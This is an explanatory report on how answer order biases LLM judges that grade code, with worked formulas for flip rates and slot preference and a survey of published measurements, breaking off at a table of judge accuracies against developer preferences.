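# How answer order distorts the grading of coding models by LLM judges

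## How do language models grade code, and where does answer order come in?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that grades other models' answers. The user gives it a task, one or more answers and instructions, and it returns a score or picks a winner. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to grade chat replies, summaries, translations and code. When a judge compares two answers, its verdict often depends on which one it reads first, so swapping them may well change the winner. Grades made this way therefore partly reflect the order of the answers rather than their quality.

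Using LLMs to judge code is a recent practice. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the software engineering literature and found one study from 2023 that used an LLM judge, 15 from 2024 and 26 from roughly the first seven months of 2025. Of those 42 studies, 27 used the judge on code that a model had written.

### Why tests are not enough

Unlike prose, code can be run, so people usually grade it with unit tests. These are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If good tests exist and only correctness matters, there is little reason to use an LLM judge.

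Often the tests do not exist. He and colleagues stress that writing them and setting up an environment to run the code takes a lot of work. Many requests to a coding assistant, such as explaining an error message or comparing two designs, also have no single right output to test for.

Existing tests can be poor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real code repositories, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

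Even sound tests stop being useful for comparison once nearly every model passes them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 such tasks. The remaining differences between strong models lie largely in things the tests do not measure, such as whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project, and is no longer than it needs to be. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected changes had bugs that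 the tests had missed, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so newer ones may do better.

Web pages and games are even harder to test. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* that a game can compile and still freeze between scenes, or show a character whose legs do not match its movement. *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,825 tasks of this sort, uses judges that can read images. The system runs each program, takes three screenshots and passes them to a judge with a checklist.

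Human reviewers could do all of this better, but they are slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, put the cost of grading 80 pairs of chat answers at 30 dollars for one human, 2 dollars for GPT-4 and 10 cents for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 matched the majority view of three human graders on only 52.7% of the pairs, compared with 71.7% for the average human, though the human figure is somewhat inflated because each grader's own vote counted towards the majority. People with tens of thousands of answers to grade still tend to use models because they cost less.

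### One task, two answers

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers and leaves the list as it was. One model writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

Another model writes this:

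```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    values.sort()
    mid = len(values) // 2
    if len(values) % 2 == 1:
        return values[mid]
    return (values[mid - 1] + values[mid]) / 2
```

Both functions return the right number, but the one that uses `sorted(values)` makes a sorted copy, while the one that uses `values.sort()` rearranges the caller's own list. This report calls them the copying answer and the in-place answer. If the list holds a month of daily temperatures, the temperatures will no longer match their dates after the in-place answer runs, and the error will appear later in another part of the program. Both functions pass a unit test that checks only the returned number.

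A judge can grade them in two ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both in the form that most later work follows. In single-answer grading, the judge sees the task and one answer, and gives a score or a pass/fail verdict. With the paper's prompt, the judge writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The copying answer might get a 9. The in-place answer might get a 5 if the judge detects that `sort()` changes the original list. Otherwise it might also get a 9, or even a 10 because of the tidy description at the top.

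FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is a current example of single-answer grading. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary tests cover whatever a program can check, while an LLM grades softer qualities such as readability and design. The LLM scores the proposed change against a written criterion, and the change meets the criterion if the score clears a threshold. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) still uses a weighted total of rubric items.

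In pairwise grading, the judge receives both answers in one prompt and picks the better one, or a tie if the instructions allow it. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues gives the instructions, the user's question, and then the two answers, under the headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge writes an explanation, then ends with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. The argument for this format is that separate scores may miss a small difference between two answers, and may shift more when the judge model changes. Its drawback is the number of comparisons. With thirty models, each task needs 435 verdicts, one for each pair, while single-answer grading needs 30.

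The prompt is a single run of text, so one answer has to come before the other. An answer's position, first or second, is its slot. Suppose the copying answer is in the first slot, and the judge prefers it because the in-place answer alters the caller's list. If the answers are swapped, the judge may reach the same verdict, or it may prefer the in-place answer and praise its documentation without mentioning the sorting. Either explanation can sound reasonable. Zheng and colleagues give a real example involving two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. In both orders, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and said it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

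The same two answers, graded once in each order, form a swap pair. Leaving ties aside, the median task has four possible outcomes:

| Winner with the copying answer first | Winner with the in-place answer first | Reading of the swap pair |
|---|---|---|
| copying | copying | consistent and right |
| in-place | in-place | consistent and wrong |
| copying | in-place | the first slot won both times |
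| in-place | copying | the second slot won both times |

A judge can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong, for example if it overlooks the sorting both times and picks the buggy function. A single changed verdict also doesn't prove that order was the cause, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a judge given exactly the same prompt twice can reach different verdicts. Position bias is a systematic preference for one slot, whichever answer is in it. It becomes visible only over many swap pairs, when the changed verdicts favor one slot more often than the other.

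### What happens to a verdict afterwards

A single verdict on a median function matters to nobody. Its effect comes from what people build out of thousands like it. The simplest product is a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie as half a win. Leaderboards that compare many models often use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each model a strength *s* and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at

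$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that leads by 1 in strength wins about 73% of the time. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

A judge's verdict can also serve as a routing label. A router is a program that decides which model should handle a request before any answer exists, often to avoid paying for an expensive model where a cheap one would do. To train it, developers can have several models answer many requests and record which one did better, or well enough. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, lists routing among their uses. Suppose the in-place answer came from the cheap model and the copying answer from the expensive one. A judge that favours the first slot will then label the median task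 "cheap model is better" or "expensive model is better" depending only on which answer came first.

When people treat recorded grades as the truth, errors of this kind are called label noise, whether they are random or systematic. If one model's answer always comes first, every error from position bias pushes that model's win rate in the same direction. If the order is chosen at random for each comparison, many of these errors cancel out in a win rate over thousands of comparisons. But the individual labels are no more accurate, which matters for a router because it learns from them.

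### The first measurements, 2023

In March 2023, the researchers who built Vicuna-13B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, published a comparison with other systems in which GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 80 questions. Many groups adopted the method because it was simple and cheap. The researchers' prompt already included an instruction to GPT-4 not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment.

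Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt with the answers in both orders and showed that the instruction was not enough. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, the effect was smaller and favored the first answer instead. Vicuna's win rate was 51.3% when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second, and swapping the order changed the result on 37 of the 80 questions.

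Answer order affected GPT-4's grading far less when one model was plainly better. Vicuna won 92.5% of GPT-4's comparisons against Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot, whether its answer came first or second, and swapping the order changed only 4 of 80 results. With ChatGPT as the judge, swapping changed 42 of the same 80. When Wang and colleagues grouped GPT-4's results by the gap between the two scores, most of the changes were in pairs a point or less apart, while results with a gap of three points or more were fairly stable. So order mostly decides close calls, at least for the stronger judge, which makes it a problem for ranking models of similar ability.

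Zheng and colleagues, a group that included Vicuna's developers, followed within weeks with a broader study. It mainly used MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, with ten questions about coding. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, which produced two very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

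| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

These figures come from models that are now more than three years old and from a deliberately hard test, with answers so alike that even a human could not always tell them apart, though people often quote them as if they described LLM judges in general. On an easier pairing, GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% of verdicts on coding questions to 42% on writing, but all the inconsistent coding verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Zheng and colleagues read the coding figure as a sign of confidence, and warn that a confident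 judge is often wrong on mathematics and code.

The two studies found opposite biases in essentially the same model. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favoured the second slot in the study by Wang's group and the first in the study by Zheng's. The studies used different prompts and answers, which suggests that a model's preference for one slot is not fixed and can't simply be measured once and subtracted.

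Both groups proposed grading every pair twice, once in each order. Wang and colleagues averaged each answer's two scores. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. Under their rule, a judge that picks the first slot both times on the median task produces a tie, which avoids recording a false winner but also leaves the bug unrecorded. They also mentioned an option that takes less computation, which is to assign the slots at random and rely on many comparisons to balance out the bias. In October 2026 Chi and colleagues still had their LLM judges compare every pair of websites twice, with the sides exchanged, and averaged the two results.

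Ten coding questions don't support firm conclusions about code, and larger studies came only in 2025. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges often gave inconsistent verdicts on software engineering tasks when the two answers were swapped. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately 26 judges graded generated code, code repairs and unit tests, and found that changing the answer order alone could shift their accuracy substantially.

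## How is the effect of order measured and told apart from random variation?

*CodeJudgeBench* and *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges on software engineering tasks, both measure the effect of order through the judge's accuracy. Each task has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge sees the correct answer first in one run and second in another. A large gap between the two accuracies shows that order matters. A small gap does not rule out an effect, because verdicts that change from right to wrong cancel out those that change from wrong to right.

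### Four kinds of swap pair

Consider a judge that has to name a winner, and a set of coding tasks with one correct and one incorrect answer each. Every swap pair falls into one of the four groups already listed for the median task:

- *r* is the share of swap pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer both times;
- *w* is the share in which it picks the incorrect answer both times;
- *f* is the share in which it picks the first slot both times;
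- *s* is the share in which it picks the second slot both times.

The four shares add up to 1. The preferred answer changes only in the *f* and *s* groups, so the flip rate is *f* + *s* and the consistency is *r* + *w*.

Now put the correct answer in the first slot. The judge is right on all the *r* pairs, and also on the *f* pairs, where it would have picked the first slot whatever stood there. Its accuracy is therefore *r* + *f*. With the correct answer in the second slot, the same reasoning gives *r* + *s*. The difference is

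$$(r + f) - (r + s) = f - s$$

The accuracy gap is |*f* − *s*|, and the flip rate is *f* + *s*. Neither share can be negative, so the gap cannot exceed the flip rate, and the two are equal only if every flip favours the same slot.

Suppose two judges each grade 300 tasks in both orders. Each is right in both orders on 180 tasks and wrong in both on 20. On the remaining 100 tasks, one judge picks each slot half the time, and the other always picks the first slot.

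| | Flips split evenly | Flips all to the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 20 |
| First slot both times | 50 | 100 |
| Second slot both times | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy, correct answer first | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy, correct answer second | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 points | 33.3 points |
| Flip rate | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For each judge, a third of the verdicts depend on order, but the accuracy test detects this in only one of them. This can happen with real judges. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Judging the Judges* that Gemini 1.5 Flash was inconsistent on about a third of its swap pairs from MT-bench, with almost no net preference for either slot.

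Published accuracies limit what the flip rate can be. Each flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, and each *w* pair contains two, so the two error rates add up to *f* + *s* + 2*w*. The flip rate is therefore at most the sum of the error rates and at least the difference between them. For the judge with 76.7% accuracy in both orders, it could be anywhere from 0 to 46.7%. Readers can know the exact rate only if the paper reports it or publishes the individual verdicts.

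### Other measures in use

Most of the alternatives can be used without knowing which answer is correct, which helps with tasks like judging readability. Shi and colleagues use three of them.

Repetition stability is about repeating a prompt without any swap. The researchers send the same prompt several times, take the share of calls that gave the most common verdict, and average this over all prompts:

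$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{calls giving the most common verdict on prompt } j}{\text{all calls on prompt } j}$$

A judge that always gives the same verdict on a prompt has a stability of 1. The lowest possible score depends on the number of calls, and Shi and colleagues made three per prompt. With two possible verdicts, at least two of the three must match, so even a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75.

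Position consistency is the share of swap pairs in which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. It equals *r* + *w* if the judge must pick a winner.

Preference fairness records which slot the inconsistent verdicts favour. It runs from −1, when the judge picks the first slot every time, to 1, when it picks the second slot every time. The formula looks complicated. It takes the number of second-slot pairs, *S*, and multiplies it by their share of all inconsistent pairs, then subtracts the same product for the *F* first-slot pairs. But this simplifies:

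$$S \cdot \frac{S}{F+S} - F \cdot \frac{F}{F+S} = S - F$$

After rescaling, preference fairness is *s* − *f*, the signed accuracy gap. Like the unsigned gap, it misses flips that cancel out. A "fair" judge with a score of 0 can still flip on a third of its pairs, so the score means little unless consistency is reported with it.

Another common statistic is |P(first slot wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the first slot's share of wins and an even split. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, each consistent pair gives the first slot one win out of two, each *f* pair gives it two and each *s* pair gives it none, so the statistic equals |*f* − *s*|/2. Its maximum is 0.5, which makes it look smaller than the other measures. For the judge above whose flips all go to the first slot, it is 0.167, although a third of the judge's verdicts flip.

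This statistic is also unreliable if each pair appears in only one order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of pairwise grading in political science, points out that an uneven split between slots may then mean only that the better items happened to be in one slot more often.

Some judges return a strength of preference instead of a bare winner. For these, *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the answer's effect from the slot's with two equations. Let *q* be the average preference for a given candidate and *b* the average preference for the first slot. Then

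$$v_{\text{forward}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{reversed}} = -q + b$$

because a real preference changes sign when the candidate moves to the other slot, and a slot preference does not. Half the sum of the two scores gives *b*, and half the difference gives *q*. On the same 500 candidates, *b* was −0.33 for the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, which leaned towards the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which leaned towards the first. As an average, *b* also lets opposite effects cancel.

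The same study had judges compare each candidate with itself, so that any verdict other than a tie could only come from position. DeepSeek called a tie in 95.8% of these comparisons, Qwen in 99.6% and Nemotron in 42.3%. The test is narrow, because a judge may recognise that two texts are identical and still be influenced by order when two different programs are about equally good.

### Ties and unreadable verdicts

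The four groups are not enough once the judge can call a tie. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sort the outcomes of a swap pair as follows:

| Outcome | Example with the median task |
|---|---|
| Consistent winner | copying answer wins in both orders |
| Strict reversal | first slot wins in both orders, or second slot does |
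| Tie in one order only | copying answer wins in one order, tie in the other |
| Stable tie | tie in both orders |

A strict reversal clearly counts as a flip and a stable tie as consistent, but researchers disagree about how to count a tie that appears in only one order. The choice can change the headline figure severalfold. When GPT-5-mini compared news summaries with the article placed before them, it flipped on 27.1% of swap pairs if it had to pick a winner. With ties allowed, strict reversals fell to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs had a tie in only one order, so the share with any disagreement between orders rose to 39.2%.

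Excluding every pair that contains a tie gives a third figure, with strict reversals making up 21% of the remaining pairs. All three figures describe the same judge on the same summaries, so "flip rate" is ambiguous unless the author says how they treated ties. In this report, it means strict reversals as a share of all swap pairs, unless the text says otherwise.

The software that reads the judge's verdict can add its own errors. One shortcut is to look only at the judge's first token (a word or piece of a word) and check whether "A" or "B" is more probable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this overstated position bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and reading one from the first token anyway returned whichever answer came first. The shortcut changed measured position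 bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

Averaged over both orders, accuracy is *r* + (*f* + *s*)/2. If a bad reading turns one *r* pair and one *w* pair into two *f* pairs, the average accuracy stays the same but the flip rate goes up. Anyone who checks only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

### Order or chance?

If a judge changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, the cause may be the new order or the judge's own randomness. A single swap can't separate the two because both vary between the runs.

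Repeating each order several times can separate the effect of order from random variation. In the table below, the judge grades the median task many times in each order, and the last two columns give the chance that two calls to the judge disagree.

| Copying answer wins when first | Copying answer wins when second | Two calls in the same order disagree | Two calls in different orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
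| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% | 50% | 34% | 50% |

In the top row, order explains everything. In the middle row it explains nothing, although a single swap would still produce a flip 42% of the time. The bottom row is a mixture, and there is an exact way to split it. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the copying answer wins when it comes first, and *p*₂ the chance that it wins when it comes second. If the calls are independent, two calls in different orders disagree with probability

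$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

and two calls in the same order disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) or 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The extra disagreement from swapping the answers, compared with repeating the same order, is therefore the square of the order effect. In the bottom row, disagreement is 50% with swapping and 34% with repetition. The difference is 16%, which is the square of the 40% order effect.

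In the same set-up, the chance of picking the first slot twice is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and the chance of picking the second slot twice is (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. The difference is *p*₁ − *p*₂. Purely random flips fall equally on both slots, so they cancel out of *f* − *s*, but the flip rate, *f* + *s*, always includes some of them. One swap per task, over many tasks, is therefore enough to estimate a judge's average lean towards a slot. If *f* and *s* are equal, as for the first judge in the 300-task example, only repeating the comparisons can show whether the flips are random or whether order favours the first slot on some tasks and the second on others.

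Four calls per pair, two in each order, over several hundred pairs are enough for a usable estimate of how often the verdict changes between orders and how often it changes between repeated calls in the same order. Telling whether order affects one particular pair takes far more calls, because an answer that wins seven of ten calls in one order and five of ten in the other could easily have done so by chance.

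*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) adds two precautions. The first is to convert each "A" or "B" verdict into the answer it refers to before analysing order, because a judge that says "A" in both orders looks stable but has changed its preference. The second is to vary the sequence of the calls. If all the swapped prompts run after the originals, a change in the service between the two batches will look like an effect of order.

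### How much of a flip rate is chance?

How much of a judge's flip rate comes from order rather than random variation depends heavily on the judge. Besides swapping the order, Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts in three separate passes over the summaries of 50 articles. GPT-4o-mini, when it had to choose, changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical passes but flipped on 45% to 47% of swap pairs, so almost all of its flips were due to order. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical passes and flipped on 21% to 26% of swap pairs, so random variation alone would account for more than half of its flip rate. By the formula above, its order effect for a typical pair was still around 30 percentage points.

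Results outside summarisation are just as mixed. *JEV versus LLMs* found the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, while swapping the order of the answers changed 8.8% of verdicts in one set of comparisons and 8.5% in another. Order clearly mattered in both sets, even though the average preference for one position was close to zero in the second. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. For two of them, changing the order changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge's flip rate would be just as misleading if published without a repeat baseline.

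*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one comparison between two models ten times in each order. Individual verdicts varied between runs by about the same amount in both orders, and the same model won overall every time. The study concludes that position bias did not cause the variation for this pair. It also warns that one model was clearly stronger, so the test could have missed an order effect on closer contests.

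High repeatability does not rule out position bias. A judge that always picks the answer in the first slot gives the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, so its repetition stability is a perfect 1. Yet swapping the answers flips every verdict, and if the correct answer appears in each slot equally often, the judge is right half the time, no better than chance. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares this sort of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large audit of LLM judges, reports that severe position bias can coexist with test-retest reliability above 0.95.

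### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated the same comparisons far more often than most studies do. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and also scored each answer separately 50 times. For each question, Yagubyan measured the share of pairwise verdicts that differed from the most common one. This share averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on roughly a third of the questions, and departed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 of the 29. The three coding questions were among the least consistent, at 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, though three questions are too few to show much about code in general.

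Yagubyan's 13.6% "flip rate" measures how often a trial's verdict differed from the majority verdict, not how often swapping the answers changed it. Two single runs disagree more often than that; the question-by-question figures for GPT-4o-mini imply a rate of about 18%. More importantly, the order of the answers varied at random across the 50 trials, so the figure mixes order effects with random variation. A judge that always picked the first slot would come out near 50%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 1 to 0 cut the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%, yet GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Either a fixed slot preference or a near tie on a service that isn't fully deterministic would produce that split.

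The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. That result is doubtful because the paper uses the label "A" for the answer shown first in one part and for GPT-4o-mini's own answer in another. If "A" in the recorded results means GPT-4o-mini's own answer, then the judge preferred its own answer on those 21 questions, a possibility that Yagubyan also raises.

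The estimate of how many votes a stable verdict needs is more reliable. One trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and eleven trials 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, 15 trials were needed for 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, not with the right answer. The answer order also has to be alternated or randomised across votes, since eleven votes in one fixed order would all share whatever bias that order brings.

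A single answer's score also varied, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers was smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

### The same request, a day later

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use an LLM to track how well solutions to arithmetic problems were progressing. They preregistered the project, fixing its methods and pass marks in advance, and required the LLM to prove stable before they would use it, but it failed twice.

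In the first campaign, the LLM read part of a solution and estimated the chance that the final answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked four solutions per problem by these estimates, then repeated the process within the same session. They required a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, but the median was 0.40. The estimates had changed by a median of only 0.007. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so there was little to rank and tiny changes were enough to reorder them. Averaging more calls would not have helped much, since the design passed none of 500 attempts in a simulation with up to 748,000 calls.

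The second campaign used a judge that ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later and got exactly the same ranking 78 times, against a required 99. This 78% is a share of exact matches, so it can't be compared with the 0.40 correlation. It is also a very strict measure, because swapping two neighbouring solutions is enough to break the match. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order, so the data look fairly reassuring for someone who only needs pairwise verdicts.

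The delay did not matter. When Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, exact agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. Four providers all showed the same kind of instability, with agreement between 74% and 88%. A model on the researchers' own hardware, with software designed to give repeatable results, reached 98.7% agreement when the machine was handling no other requests and 89.3% when it was. Server load can therefore cause variation of this size, but the test does not show that it did so at the commercial providers.

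None of this involved code or swapped answers, and the near-identical solutions made it an unusually hard test. Even so, the repeat baseline for a swap test has to come from the same service under similar load. This check can be small. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown in advance that neither pass mark could be reached.

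## How often do judges of code change their verdict when the answers are swapped?

In published results, judges change their verdict on anywhere from about 2% to more than half of swap pairs. The lowest rates come from strong models judging answers to questions they can mostly solve themselves, though only some of those questions involve code. The highest come from weaker models comparing long chat answers about code. Few studies of code report a flip rate directly, so most of the rates for code are limits calculated from published accuracies.

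### When tests show which program works

The largest test on code is *CodeJudgeBench*, with 5,352 pairs of answers built from 1,055 programming-contest problems. Jiang and colleagues had models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro write several solutions to each problem, and ran them against the problem's unit tests. They made 2,103 pairs by matching a solution that passed every test with one that failed at least one. Another 2,409 pairs cover code repair, where the judge sees a faulty program, its error message and two attempted fixes. In the remaining 840, each answer is a unit test with an input and an expected output, and one of the two expected outputs is wrong.

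Labels like these cover only what the tests check. The two median functions both return the right number, so they could never form a pair here.

The judges had to name a winner, and the general-purpose ones wrote their own solution before comparing the two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, averaging 82% across the three tasks and both answer orders. All the models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

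The judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B, an open model trained specifically to judge, favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct answer first in code generation and second in code repair, so a judge's preference can reverse between programming tasks.

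A 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Even on the smallest task, with 840 pairs, a judge that changed its verdict at random on half of them would rarely show a gap above five points. Gaps of two or three points, however, could easily be chance.

The flip rates behind these gaps are uncertain. On code generation, the published accuracies allow a flip rate of up to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 67% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so we can't tell from them which judge flips more often.

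Order also doesn't explain all the errors. On the code generation pairs classed as hard, most judges scored below 50% even after averaging over both orders. A preference for one slot can't cause that, because on its own it would leave a judge at 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 37%, so it chose the broken program in both orders on at least 27% of the hard pairs. The low scores are partly due to how Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs. They classed a pair as hard if few of the best judges got it right, so the hard group consists of pairs that LLM judges tend to get wrong.

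A revised version of the benchmark, again with 26 judges, appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Jiang and colleagues added tests in which they renamed variables or inserted misleading comments. They found that these changes made every judge unstable, just as changing the order of the answers did.

### Two small judges on the same pairs

*Bias in the Loop* reuses these pairs and publishes the accuracy for each slot, which allows a closer look at two small open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-4B is a general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was trained largely on code. Both received the same prompt.

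| Judge and task | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Gap, and slot favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code generation | 67.5% | 75.4% | 7.9 points, second |
| Qwen3-4B, code repair | 74.4% | 79.8% | 5.4 points, second |
| Qwen3-4B, test writing | 58.4% | 71.1% | 12.7 points, second |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code generation | 61.0% | 44.3% | 16.7 points, first |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code repair | 67.4% | 49.3% | 18.1 points, first |
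| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, test writing | 62.4% | 38.0% | 24.4 points, first |

The two judges favor opposite answer positions on the same programs, and the specialist is more biased. On test writing, its accuracy averages 50.2% across the two orders, which is no better than guessing. Someone who saw only the 62.4% from one order would think it had some skill.

Qwen3-4B, the general judge, gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of inputs, often writing until it ran out of space, while the specialist did so on about 99%. Qwen3-4B's accuracies must therefore leave out the unanswered pairs, and the pairs it answered in one order may not be the same as those it answered in the other. That difference could explain some of the gap in its accuracy between the two orders.

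Both judges were more sensitive to order on hard pairs. In code generation, Qwen3-4B's gap was 0.6 points on easy pairs and 12.2 on hard ones, and the specialist's rose from 11.7 to 20.1. This fits the first studies of chat answers, where order affected verdicts mostly when the answers were close in quality. A judge that detects a bug in one program has a reason to pick the other, whichever comes first.

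The study also put misleading notes in the prompt. One described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive, and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. The note stayed the same when the programs were swapped, so it gave no information about either one. With this note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 92.6% on code generation when the correct answer came first and 8.4% when it came second. The 84-point gap means the model picked whichever answer came first in both orders on at least 84% of the pairs.

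Another note, which called the first answer extended and highly detailed and the second concise, pushed the same judge the other way, to 30.4% with the correct answer first and 72.1% with it second. Qwen3-4B reacted less strongly but in the same directions. A note calling the first answer a refined revision of the second reversed Qwen3-4B's usual lean, giving 76.7% with the correct answer first and 65.5% with it second. So a judge's preference for one slot depends on the whole prompt as much as on the model. An evaluation that always listed the revised patch first and labelled it as revised could create a strong lean in a judge that had shown little.

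The third judge, an unspecified GPT model, graded the pairs only with the correct answer first, to save money, so its results can't show how much order mattered. Without a note, it scored 80% on code generation, 83% on repair and 77% on test writing. With notes, its test-writing score ranged from 61% to 84%. The higher scores don't indicate better judging, because a note that favors the first answer also favors the correct one.

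### When developers' choices are the standard

Unlike contest problems, much of what developers ask for has no right answer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges against the preferences of real users, with about 500 pairs of answers for each of three kinds of work. These were code completion, where a developer picks one of two suggestions inside an editor; editing, where the developer highlights some code and describes a change; and chat about programming. The judge has to pick one of the two answers, and its verdict is correct if it matches the user's choice.

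Mittal and colleagues graded every pair in both orders and published two accuracies for each judge. The first covers only the pairs on which the judge picked the same answer both times. The second covers all pairs and counts the inconsistent ones as wrong. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B in chat confirm this reading: 66.83% is 139 correct verdicts out of 208 consistent pairs, and 27.8% is 139 out of all 500 pairs. Dividing the second accuracy by the first gives the share of pairs with a usable and consistent verdict, which for Llama is 208 out of 500, or 42%.

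| Judge | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 72% | 81% |
| o3-mini | 81% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 55% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 61% | 42% |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 77% | 57% | 83% |
| Atla Selene 1 70B | 74% | 56% | 36% |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini 8B | 64% | 61% | 30% |
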